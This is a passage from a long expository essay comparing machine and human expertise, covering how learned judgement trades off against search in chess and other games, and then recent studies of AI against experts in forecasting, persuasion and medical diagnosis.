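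The brain, however, did far more total computation than the phone. The phone's processor ran at 528 million cycles a second, while even Moravec's low estimate for the brain was 10^14 operations a second. If one cycle counts as one operation, the brain did nearly 200,000 times as much computation.

| What both sides have in equal amounts | Likely winner |
|---|---|
| Time on the clock | the engine, even on a phone |
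| Total computation, counted as above | the engine |
| Chess positions examined | the grandmaster, against a classical engine |

Like Deep Blue, the phone spent almost all its computation on chess positions. A machine would need judgement at least as good as the grandmaster's to beat him on equal terms in the bottom row, and a classical engine's was not that good.

### Practice before the contest

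None of these tests slows down the machine's learning. AlphaStar began with recordings of 971,000 human games. At about ten minutes per game, watching them all nonstop would take a person more than 18 years. It then trained for 44 days in a league of programs that played each other. The earlier versions that beat MaNa had each played for the equivalent of hundreds of years, according to Korzekwa. When DeepMind later limited the program to human speed in its online games, the program kept everything it had learned in training.

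GT Sophy's practice is easier to compare with a person's. It drove for more than 45,000 hours, which would take a person over 15 years at eight hours a day. Nobody could have practised the game for that long, because it had been on sale for less than four years when GT Sophy first raced the champions. The game ran only at its normal speed, but GT Sophy fitted in the hours by driving up to 20 cars at once on each of at least ten PlayStation consoles.

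GT Sophy's training record gives some idea of how well it could have driven with less practice. Wurman and colleagues report that it was faster than 95 per cent of the players in their reference data within a day or two, and needed at least nine more days to reach its best. With 200 cars running, one or two days is about 5,000 to 10,000 hours of driving, roughly what a dedicated person might manage in several years. At that stage it was a very good driver but not yet a champion. The comparison favours the people in one respect, because they already knew what a road was and how a car behaves when they came to the game, while GT Sophy had to learn to drive from nothing.

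## Whether learned judgement can replace search

GT Sophy did all its practice before the contest, so on race day it could respond almost at once. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, the computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell described a general trade-off between preparation, which stores knowledge for instant retrieval, and deliberation, which works out an answer when it's needed, usually by search. He plotted stored knowledge against search and drew curves connecting the combinations that give equal performance.

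Human chess masters and chess machines have reached roughly the same strength with very different mixes of knowledge and search. A human master knows perhaps 50,000 patterns and examines at most a few hundred positions before moving. Hitech, a chess machine of the 1980s, reached master strength with far fewer rules by examining about 175,000 positions a second. This comparison doesn't show how much extra knowledge it takes to replace a given amount of search, or whether any amount of knowledge would let a machine beat the best people with no search at all.

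### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero relied much more on knowledge than earlier engines. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with one minute for each move. Although AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

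AlphaZero has one neural network with two outputs, a policy and a value. Its search consists of many simulated lines of play, all starting from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score on

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, and P is the probability that the policy assigns to it. n is the number of times the program has tried the move, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move along the way. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

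Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried Black's moves 100 times. A knight move with a P of 0.40 has had 59 of those tries and has a Q of 0.40, meaning an expected score of 40 per cent. Its total is 0.40 + 0.40 × 10/60, or about 0.47. A capture with a P of 0.30, a Q of 0.37 and 39 tries has a total of about 0.45. A strange rook move has a P of only 0.02 and has had two tries. If its Q is 0.35, its total is 0.42 and the search tries the knight move next. If its Q is 0.45, its total is 0.52 and the search tries the rook move next. The policy therefore determines which moves get tried early on, but good evaluations can lead the search to explore a move that the policy ranked low, as happened with AlphaGo's move 37.

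AlphaZero also learned its judgement from search. As it played against itself, training brought the network's values closer to the results of the games and its policy closer to the share of simulations that the search had given each move. The network learned to predict what a search would conclude, so the next search could start from better guesses. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training and played 44 million games. If a game lasts about 100 moves, counting both sides, that makes about 3.5 trillion simulations, which would take the machine that played Stockfish about 17 months.

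### Was the match fair?

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, objected to the conditions. Each move got a fixed minute, so Stockfish couldn't use its rules for saving time for difficult positions. It ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined, which he considered far too little. This version of Stockfish was also a year old and played without its usual library of openings.

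DeepMind answered most of the criticism of the original match conditions with a longer match, published in *Science* in 2018. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish had much more memory than before. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest, a lead of about 52 Elo points. This suggests the original conditions may have exaggerated its superiority, though the two matches differed in several ways. AlphaZero still won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's time.

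AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish but probably did several hundred times as much arithmetic, which it used to judge each position well. The version of its network in a later DeepMind study has 27.6 million weights and uses most of them once for each of the board's 64 squares, so one evaluation takes more than a billion multiplications. At 80,000 evaluations a second, that is around 10^14 multiplications a second. Stockfish's 64 threads, at perhaps three billion cycles a second each, had about 2 × 10^11 cycles a second in total, or fewer than 3,000 per position. The match is therefore good evidence that accurate judgement can make up for a narrower search, but not that a slower computer would have been enough.

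### Playing with the search switched off

A direct test is to remove the search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues did this with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They entered three versions of each in a tournament with other engines, where every pair played 400 games.

| How the program chooses a move | Network evaluations per move | AlphaZero | Leela |
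|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 1 | 1777 | 2292 |
| Value network compares every legal move | about 30 | 1992 | 2418 |
| Search guided by both | 400 | 2470 | 2858 |

With the policy alone, the program looks at the position once and plays the move with the highest probability. In the middle row, it makes each legal move in turn, has the value network evaluate the resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This method considers every legal move but not the opponent's replies, and it added 126 Elo points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero. Search also considers the replies, and it added another 440 points for Leela and 478 for AlphaZero. By the Elo formula, Leela with search would score about 96 points in 100 games against its own policy network.

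The search row also combines the two outputs for the first time, so some of the 440 points may come from the combination rather than from looking further ahead. But the search was small, at only 400 simulations. AlphaZero ran that many in a two-hundredth of a second in its match with Stockfish, so searching for a full minute would widen the gap. These networks also learned to guide a search, and a network built to play without one might do better alone.

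Leela's value network with no further search was only 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Better judgement can therefore replace a modest search by a program with worse judgement. But Leela still gained hundreds of points from searching, so its judgement was far from good enough to replace its own search.

Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between engines that differ in their training and in the information they have about a game's earlier moves. The comparison within each program is safer.

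The gap was much larger in Go. In DeepMind's 2017 tests, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, was rated 5185 with search and 3055 when it just played its network's preferred move. The network alone was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and almost 700 points weaker than the one that beat Lee Sedol. Rating gaps in Go and chess aren't directly comparable, because strong chess players draw so often that their ratings bunch together, as Silver and colleagues note. Still, on these figures AlphaGo Zero's network played at the level of a good professional at best, and needed search to reach a superhuman level.

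### Twenty-four years of calculation in one network

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network to play without search. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second on every legal move in each position. That produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days, or 24 years. They then trained networks, the largest with 270 million weights, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, the largest network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate.

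This is amortisation, which means doing heavy computation during training so that good answers come quickly later. TD-Gammon, which played backgammon with almost no search, is an early example. The chess network can't simply have memorised Stockfish's answers, because most positions in a new game have never occurred before. On 10,000 chess puzzles, of which only 1.3 per cent had starting positions in the training data, it found the whole solution 95.4 per cent of the time.

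In blitz games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, but its rating against other programs on the site was only 2299. They offer three possible reasons for the gap. The two ratings come from largely separate pools of players. Programs play on in hopeless positions where people would resign, and the network sometimes failed to convert a winning position. It also made occasional tactical mistakes that a program was more likely to exploit.

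A network that only judges positions can have trouble finishing won games, as this one did. If mate in three and mate in five both count as a 100 per cent chance of winning, the network has no basis for choosing between them, and it can keep switching plans without ever giving mate. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were practically certain to win. The network therefore had a little help from search, but only in positions it had already won.

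Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the label "grandmaster" overstates what searchless networks have shown. As of August 2026, they wrote, nobody had tested such a network at classical time controls, the slow games in which people earn the title. Apart from online blitz, they found only one record of a searchless network playing a person, five games against someone rated 2100. This matters because grandmasters play better with more time, while a network that evaluates each move only once cannot use it. The rating of 2895 shows that learned judgement can beat strong players when they are short of time.

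The network was also much weaker than its teacher, Stockfish, which was rated 412 points higher in the tournament, at 2711, with a twentieth of a second per move. Larger networks did better, but going from 136 million weights to 270 million added only about 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether even larger networks would match Stockfish. A network that only copies a fixed teacher is unlikely to greatly surpass it. AlphaZero didn't have this limit because it learned from its own search, which improved whenever the network did.

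Puzzle scores can overstate how well these networks play. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a strong searchless network on puzzles alone, its tactics improved more than those of any other version they tried, but its rating fell by roughly 260 points. Most positions in a real game have no brilliant winning move, so a network that always looks for one plays badly.

### An exchange rate between training and search

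Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured something close to Newell's curves using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes by AlphaZero's method and saved 2,800 snapshots of them at various stages. On a 9 × 9 board, he varied how many positions some of them searched, from 1 to 512.

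With ten times as much computation in training, the program could reach the same playing strength using about a fifteenth of the computation during play. This trade-off held until the program was examining just one position per move. At this rate, cutting a search to a five-hundredth of its size would take about 200 times as much training computation.

A program is trained once but searches at every move. Suppose training it takes as much computation as choosing a million moves by search. Ten times as much training uses the equivalent of another nine million moves, and reduces the computation for every later move by fourteen-fifteenths. The extra training therefore saves computation overall after about 9.6 million moves, which makes it worthwhile for a program that millions of people will use but not for one that will play a single match.

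The rate surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's answers in every position that might come up.

Jones also found that a Hex program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. The odds are the same in a game where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. This game is the baker's problem with perfect judgement, where the only way to improve is to look at more sites. Perhaps more computation gives a Hex program more strategies to pick from, although Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

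Hex on this board is simple enough for his best programs to play perfectly, so a network may be able to learn almost everything a search could find. Chess and Go are far larger, and training could replace search at a worse rate there. The 2,130-point gap between AlphaGo Zero with and without search suggests that search still helped a great deal after extensive training.

### Calculation inside the network

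A program that runs its network once and plays the move the network ranks highest may still be calculating ahead inside the network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such calculation in Leela's policy network. This network processes the board in 15 successive layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each square.

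The researchers ran the network on a puzzle, and then on a slightly altered board where a different move was best. They then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If this made the network's answer worse, the square must have held information that the network needed. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most important square was where the player's *following* move would land, two steps into the future. Replacing that square's numbers in the tenth layer typically cut the probability of the right move from 50 per cent to 13. Doing the same to the most sensitive of the other 61 squares would have cut it only to about 37.

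Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that passes information from the square of the later move back to the square of the present one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this part to zero was enough to cut a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. They trained a simple program to read the player's following move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92 per cent of the time.

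These results come from about 22,500 puzzles out of 900,000, chosen because Leela solved them and a weaker network didn't. They show that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary positions. Its look-ahead is also limited because its 15 layers do the same amount of work on every position, whereas a search can run longer on hard ones. Adding layers may not help much. When Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks with equal numbers of weights, a 16-layer network solved 81 per cent of puzzles and a 32-layer network solved slightly fewer.

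So a network's "judgement" may include some compressed calculation, and the line between judging and searching is less clear than it looks in the table of ratings. The table measures the value of a search that can continue as long as time allows.

### Solutions found and then dropped

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. Playing strength rose from 609 after the first layer to 1670 after the fourteenth, and the last layer raised it to 2268. Yet in many puzzles an earlier layer ranked the right move first and the full network played a different one. In some of these puzzles, the right move was an immediate checkmate.

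Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of them, but the network usually preferred a quiet move. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working, but the late layers gave more weight to safety. When the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

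A preference for safe moves is sensible in most positions, and the last layer made the network much stronger overall. But that preference fails in the rare positions where a sacrifice wins. Search can fix this kind of error because it tests the sacrifice in the actual position and doesn't rely on how sacrifices usually turn out. Given enough search, Leela did solve the forgotten puzzles. Often a single step of search would have been enough. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's preferred move. This may partly explain why using the value network to compare every legal move worked better than trusting the policy.

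### A champion built on search

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares to which their own pieces can move. A player may have to allow for a million possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, consider what the opponent knows, and sometimes choose moves at random to stay unpredictable. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game at a superhuman level, mainly by searching.

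Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen. On each turn it samples up to a few hundred of them and builds a game tree from these and from its earlier calculations. It then computes a strategy for each side that the other could not easily exploit, and uses those strategies to decide which parts of the tree to extend. It repeats the last two steps until time runs out.

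Obscuro judges positions with the neural network from Stockfish 14, which was trained on ordinary chess, where nothing is hidden. Obscuro had no training in Fog of War chess. On ordinary consumer hardware, it won 97 of 100 games against players of varied strength, then beat the top-ranked player 16 games to four, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move.

Obscuro still depended heavily on the judgement it borrowed from Stockfish. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's network with a crude formula that counted pieces and visible squares, the full version scored 81.9 per cent against the simplified one, a lead of about 262 Elo points. Each doubling of thinking time also helped, but by less as the times grew longer. The score against a copy given half as long fell from about 56 per cent at a fraction of a second to about 52 per cent at 16 seconds. The eight doublings from a sixteenth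 of a second to 16 seconds add up to about 240 points, so good evaluation was worth about as much as 256 times more thinking time.

The search method also mattered, since Obscuro scored 55 per cent against the best earlier program even with the crude formula. Zhang and Sandholm say their result demonstrates "the power of search alone", which seems too strong, since Stockfish's network took a great deal of computation to produce. A fairer reading is that search allowed judgement learned in one game to work in another, for which nobody had prepared any. By contrast, AlphaStar reached the top league in StarCraft II, a larger game with hidden information, through learning alone.

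### How much human experts calculate

De Groot found that the best chess players look little further ahead than others, which suggests that human skill comes almost entirely from stored knowledge. But he relied on players thinking aloud, and they can't report everything they consider.

Bas van Opheusden, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues studied a simpler game in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. Players try to get four in a row on a board of four by nine squares. The researchers wrote a program that chose moves as a person might. It evaluated positions by counting patterns such as three in a row, searched the most promising lines, dropped unpromising ones and sometimes overlooked a pattern. They then adjusted the program until its choices matched each player's, which gave an estimate of how far ahead the player was looking. Stronger players looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and among the many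 people who played on their phones. The program also predicted how long players took and where they looked, which makes it more likely that the estimates reflect real planning. However, the estimates still depend on the model, and experts at this game have practised for far less time than a grandmaster.

In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested the same question on expert chess and Go by trying to predict people's moves. The chess test started with Maia-3, a network that uses pattern recognition to predict the moves of players of a given rating. Carlson had Stockfish search each of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves in every position, then trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's predictions using the results. An otherwise identical network was trained on the same games without the search results. If strong players choose by recognition alone, and Maia-3 recognises the same patterns they do, the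 search results should not improve the predictions.

| Players | Reduction in prediction error from adding search |
|---|---|
| Chess, online rating 2800–2900 | 2.3% |
| Chess, 2900–3000 | 5.1% |
| Chess, above 3000 | 9.6% |
| Go, amateurs of 5–6 dan | −0.1% |
| Go, amateurs of 7 dan and above | 0.0% |
| Go, professionals, 2014–15 | 1.8% |
| Go, professionals, 2025 | 2.2% |

The error here measures, on a logarithmic scale, how low a probability the model gave the move the person played. Search reduced it most, by 41 per cent, where Maia-3's top-ranked move failed tactically and the player avoided it. Carlson concludes that the experts had calculated ahead. The Go professionals of 2014–15 had no superhuman programs to learn from, so they can't have been repeating moves learned from one.

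The results fit that conclusion but don't prove it. Maia-3 predicts the very best players' moves poorly, and a player who simply recognised more patterns than Maia-3 would also choose moves that Stockfish rates highly. This makes the large figures for online chess the most doubtful. They could also include players secretly using an engine, although Carlson removed every account Lichess had flagged. The Go figures are smaller but more trustworthy, because the network that predicted those moves was trained on professional games. Professionals therefore seem to calculate in a way that affects their choices, while amateurs' calculation, if they do any, seems too unreliable to show up in the figures.

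The experts rarely chose a move outside the pattern network's list. Even chess players rated above 3000 played one of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves 99.7 per cent of the time. Similarly, when the searchless network that Miłosz and colleagues studied failed a puzzle, the winning move was its second choice 71 per cent of the time. In both cases, recognition had usually already brought up the right move, and calculation only had to change the order.

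## How far machines exceed experts outside games

A chess engine can try a move in its search, calculate what follows and take the move back. Few decisions outside games allow that, and the list of possible actions is rarely complete. Chess engines' lead over grandmasters may therefore be a poor guide to how far machines can surpass doctors or political analysts.

### The dispute about limits

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is a potential superintelligence. They regard chess as an exception, a task where human limits matter so much that a machine can get far ahead. In many other tasks, they argue, trained people are already close to the limit, and most of the remaining error is irreducible because it comes from chance in the events themselves. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully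 outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

Suppose that everything anyone could know today gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning. On the simplest version of the Brier score, (p − x)², a forecaster who says 70 per cent will average 0.21 over many such elections, and one who says 80 per cent will average 0.22. The ten-point mistake adds only 0.01 to the score, and nobody could have avoided the other 0.21.

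Kahneman and Klein agree in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition needs stable cues and quick feedback. They call an environment with stable cues "valid". Poker is valid even though chance decides many hands, because the odds never change. The stock market is much less valid, because traders act on any reliable cue until it stops being useful.

Machines are also limited where the available cues don't predict the outcome. But Kahneman and Klein expected formulas to beat people where the cues are weakly predictive, because a formula can find a faint pattern in thousands of cases and apply it the same way every time. So even where the highest possible accuracy is low, people may be far below it, as Sotala also argued. Goldberg's psychologists, for example, were much less accurate than the best linear formula, which was itself only modestly accurate.

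*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. Researchers have now tested both directly.

### Superforecasters from 2024 against the AI of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are market questions, about events that people are already forecasting or betting on at sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

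In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from a firm called Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute cautioned that the margins of error overlapped, which is more consistent with parity than with a machine lead.

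Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what the scores on market questions measure. ForecastBench takes the squared error of each forecast and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the same question. It averages these differences and adds back the market's average error across all questions. If the result is B, the published index is

100 × (1 − √B)

On the 57 market questions that have been settled, the superforecasters' average squared error was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding that difference to the market's overall average of 0.0769 gives the superforecasters an adjusted error of 0.0596. Its square root is 0.244, so they score 100 × (1 − 0.244), or 75.6.

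| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the market price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply repeated the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The people and most of the models saw the market price from ten days before their forecasts were due. Superforecasters scored 4.7 points better than that price alone, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points better. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did reliably worse than the price. Without the price, ForecastBench's own models would have scored little better than someone who always answered 50 per cent, so much of their apparent skill on these questions came from the market.

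The superforecasters and the AI systems did not compete on equal terms. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since then, using whatever search tools and combinations of models their makers chose. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally do best in teams that discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. It matters particularly here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about teams.

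AI systems did better on dataset questions. In a preliminary ranking based only on those questions, 17 entries placed above the superforecasters. The institute suggests that language models are well suited to this work because it involves looking up a lot of data and calculating how often similar things have happened. A person could do the same calculations but would take much longer.

### The same questions at the same time

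Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a fairer contest from January to April 2026. Ten professional forecasters and ten of the best bots (programs that research and answer questions automatically) forecast the same 99 events. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts and compared the two teams on a scale where 0 means equal accuracy.

The bots scored −1.25, with an error range of −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow win could have been due to chance. In the previous contest, held in the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

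The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead by 3.47 on the 21 questions that asked for a number and behind by 2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, though a bot lead on numerical questions would fit the results on dataset questions.

Nine of the ten professionals also outscored every individual bot. The best bot trailed the human team by 4.51. Teams of two to ten bots trailed by only about 2, perhaps because averaging removed some of the noise. Larger teams did worse than these because each added bot was weaker than the ones before it.

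Metaculus also entered its own bots, all with the same instructions. Where two of them used the same language model and news service, the one set to reason for longer scored higher. GPT-5.2 scored 8.62 with more reasoning and 6.47 with less, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.94 with more and 6.20 with less. The margins of error overlap, but both differences suggest that more reasoning helps when the information stays the same. Only one of Metaculus's bots finished in the overall top 20. Many of the bots ahead of it did more elaborate research, so gathering information probably mattered too.

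On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in the seasonal forecasting contest, which has hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship and what a barrel of Brent oil would cost, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*. The final ranking doesn't show how close the contest was. Top human forecasters also use AI for research, so some of the people who lost to the AIs may have had help from AI themselves.

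In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one such system whether the rate of colds and similar infections in America would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper programs and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, attributes the machines' success mainly to speed. He says an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour, though its judgement is generally worse than a person's. He thinks people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

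That is one insider's opinion, and these contests can't confirm it. They can compare the accuracy of final estimates, because most questions specify the possible outcomes in advance. But they don't control research time, so a better estimate could come from reading faster, considering more explanations or weighing the same evidence better. Giving people and machines the same file of evidence would separate the effects of research and judgement.

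Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because a near tie between teams isn't a meaningful machine lead. The bots' rapid progress should now stall if both sides are close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. A clear lead for the bots would show that people had not reached that limit.

Decisions also need conditional forecasts, which most of these contests don't test. A government choosing a policy wants to know what would happen *if* it adopted that policy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts there still thought the systems were behind top superforecasters.

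### Persuasion at a human pace

Research on persuasion offers better evidence about speed, because one experiment slowed the AI down. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after chatting with a person or an AI. They weren't told which it was. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among participants who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

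The human persuaders included 87 winners of an online persuasion tournament and 19 professional fundraisers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points of opinion shifted | AI's lead over them |
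|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

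Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI wait about as long as the debaters before replying and write messages of about the same length. Normally it answered within a second and wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these restrictions, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

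This experiment is unusually direct evidence for speed, but the researchers made the AI both reply later and write less. A fast reply probably does little to persuade anyone by itself, so message length may explain most of the effect. Testing an AI that wrote long messages slowly would separate the two.

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across groups of people and versions of the AI, the number of claims closely predicted how much opinions changed. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade a little, that a large number may look like a strong case, or that more claims may make it more likely that one suits the listener. The last would be an advantage in breadth, with the listener choosing among the claims.

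The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, however. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which puts their new total between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims but was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive, or the debaters may have won people over in other ways.

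These results offer less evidence of more accurate judgement. The restricted AI was only as persuasive as world-class debaters, so there is no sign that it chose its arguments more skilfully. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity. This experiment did not restrict the AI, so its lead could have come from speed, better arguments or both.

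When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the experiments on opinion, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the experiments, strangers communicated by text, whereas a fundraiser usually works face to face.

Still, these results contradict the claim that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in text. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, and giving away a few pence is a weak test of that.

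### The right diagnosis, on the list or at the top

Doctors often start with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the patient's symptoms. If the disease the patient has is missing from the list, the doctor failed to come up with it, and if it is ranked too low, the doctor usually misjudged how likely it was. Few other fields have records that distinguish these two errors so clearly.

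*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, a 2025 *Nature* paper by Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google, compared twenty doctors with a medical language model on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list of up to ten diseases included the right one in 59 per cent of cases, against 34 per cent for doctors without any aids. Doctors reached 44 per cent when they could use search engines and their usual medical references, and 52 per cent when they also had the model's help.

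The model ranked the right diagnosis first in about 29 per cent of cases, and the unaided doctors did so in about 16 per cent. When the right diagnosis was on their lists, both put it first about half the time, so the model's advantage in this study seems to have been mostly breadth. Its ranking may have been slightly better than this comparison suggests, because it also had to rank diagnoses in harder cases that the doctors had missed. But listing ten diseases out of thousands already takes judgement, as proposing moves does for a policy network.

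Later models also improved at ranking. In a study first released in December 2024 and extended in 2025, Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 cases from the same journal. The model listed the right diagnosis in 78 per cent of cases and ranked it first in 52 per cent, or two-thirds of the cases where it was listed.

The study also compared a later version of the model with two senior doctors, giving each the same text from the records of nearly 80 patients at a Boston emergency department. Using the information on file when patients had just arrived, the model identified the diagnosis or something very close to it in about two-thirds of cases, while the doctors did so in about 55 and 50 per cent. By the time patients were admitted to the hospital, with much more information on file, the model's lead over the better doctor had shrunk to a few percentage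 points. Because the model and the doctors read the same records, better information can't explain the model's lead. The study doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught up with more time.

Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft found a much larger gap in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 of the journal's cases into exercises in which the participant starts with a short summary, asks questions, orders tests at realistic prices and then commits to one diagnosis. Microsoft's system, which has one model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, was right in 80 per cent of cases, while 21 experienced general doctors averaged 20 per cent.

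The doctors were not allowed to use search engines, language models or any other reference source. They were generalists facing some of the hardest cases in medicine, which they would in practice look up or refer to a specialist. In McDuff and colleagues' study, search and references alone raised doctors' scores by about ten points. The fourfold lead therefore overstates the machine's advantage over doctors as they normally work.

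The Microsoft study also tested OpenAI's o3 without the panel. The model was right almost as often, in 79 per cent of cases, but its tests cost about $7,850 per patient, compared with about $2,400 for the panel and just under $3,000 for the doctors. The panel therefore helped mainly by deciding which tests were worth their price.

Another Google team, led by Tao Tu, separated gathering information from interpreting it. In their 2025 study, a diagnostic model called AMIE and 20 primary care doctors used text chat to interview actors playing patients. AMIE made more accurate diagnoses. The researchers then had it diagnose the same patients from the doctors' interviews instead of its own, and its accuracy hardly changed. The doctors had asked good enough questions, so AMIE's advantage came from drawing better conclusions from the answers.

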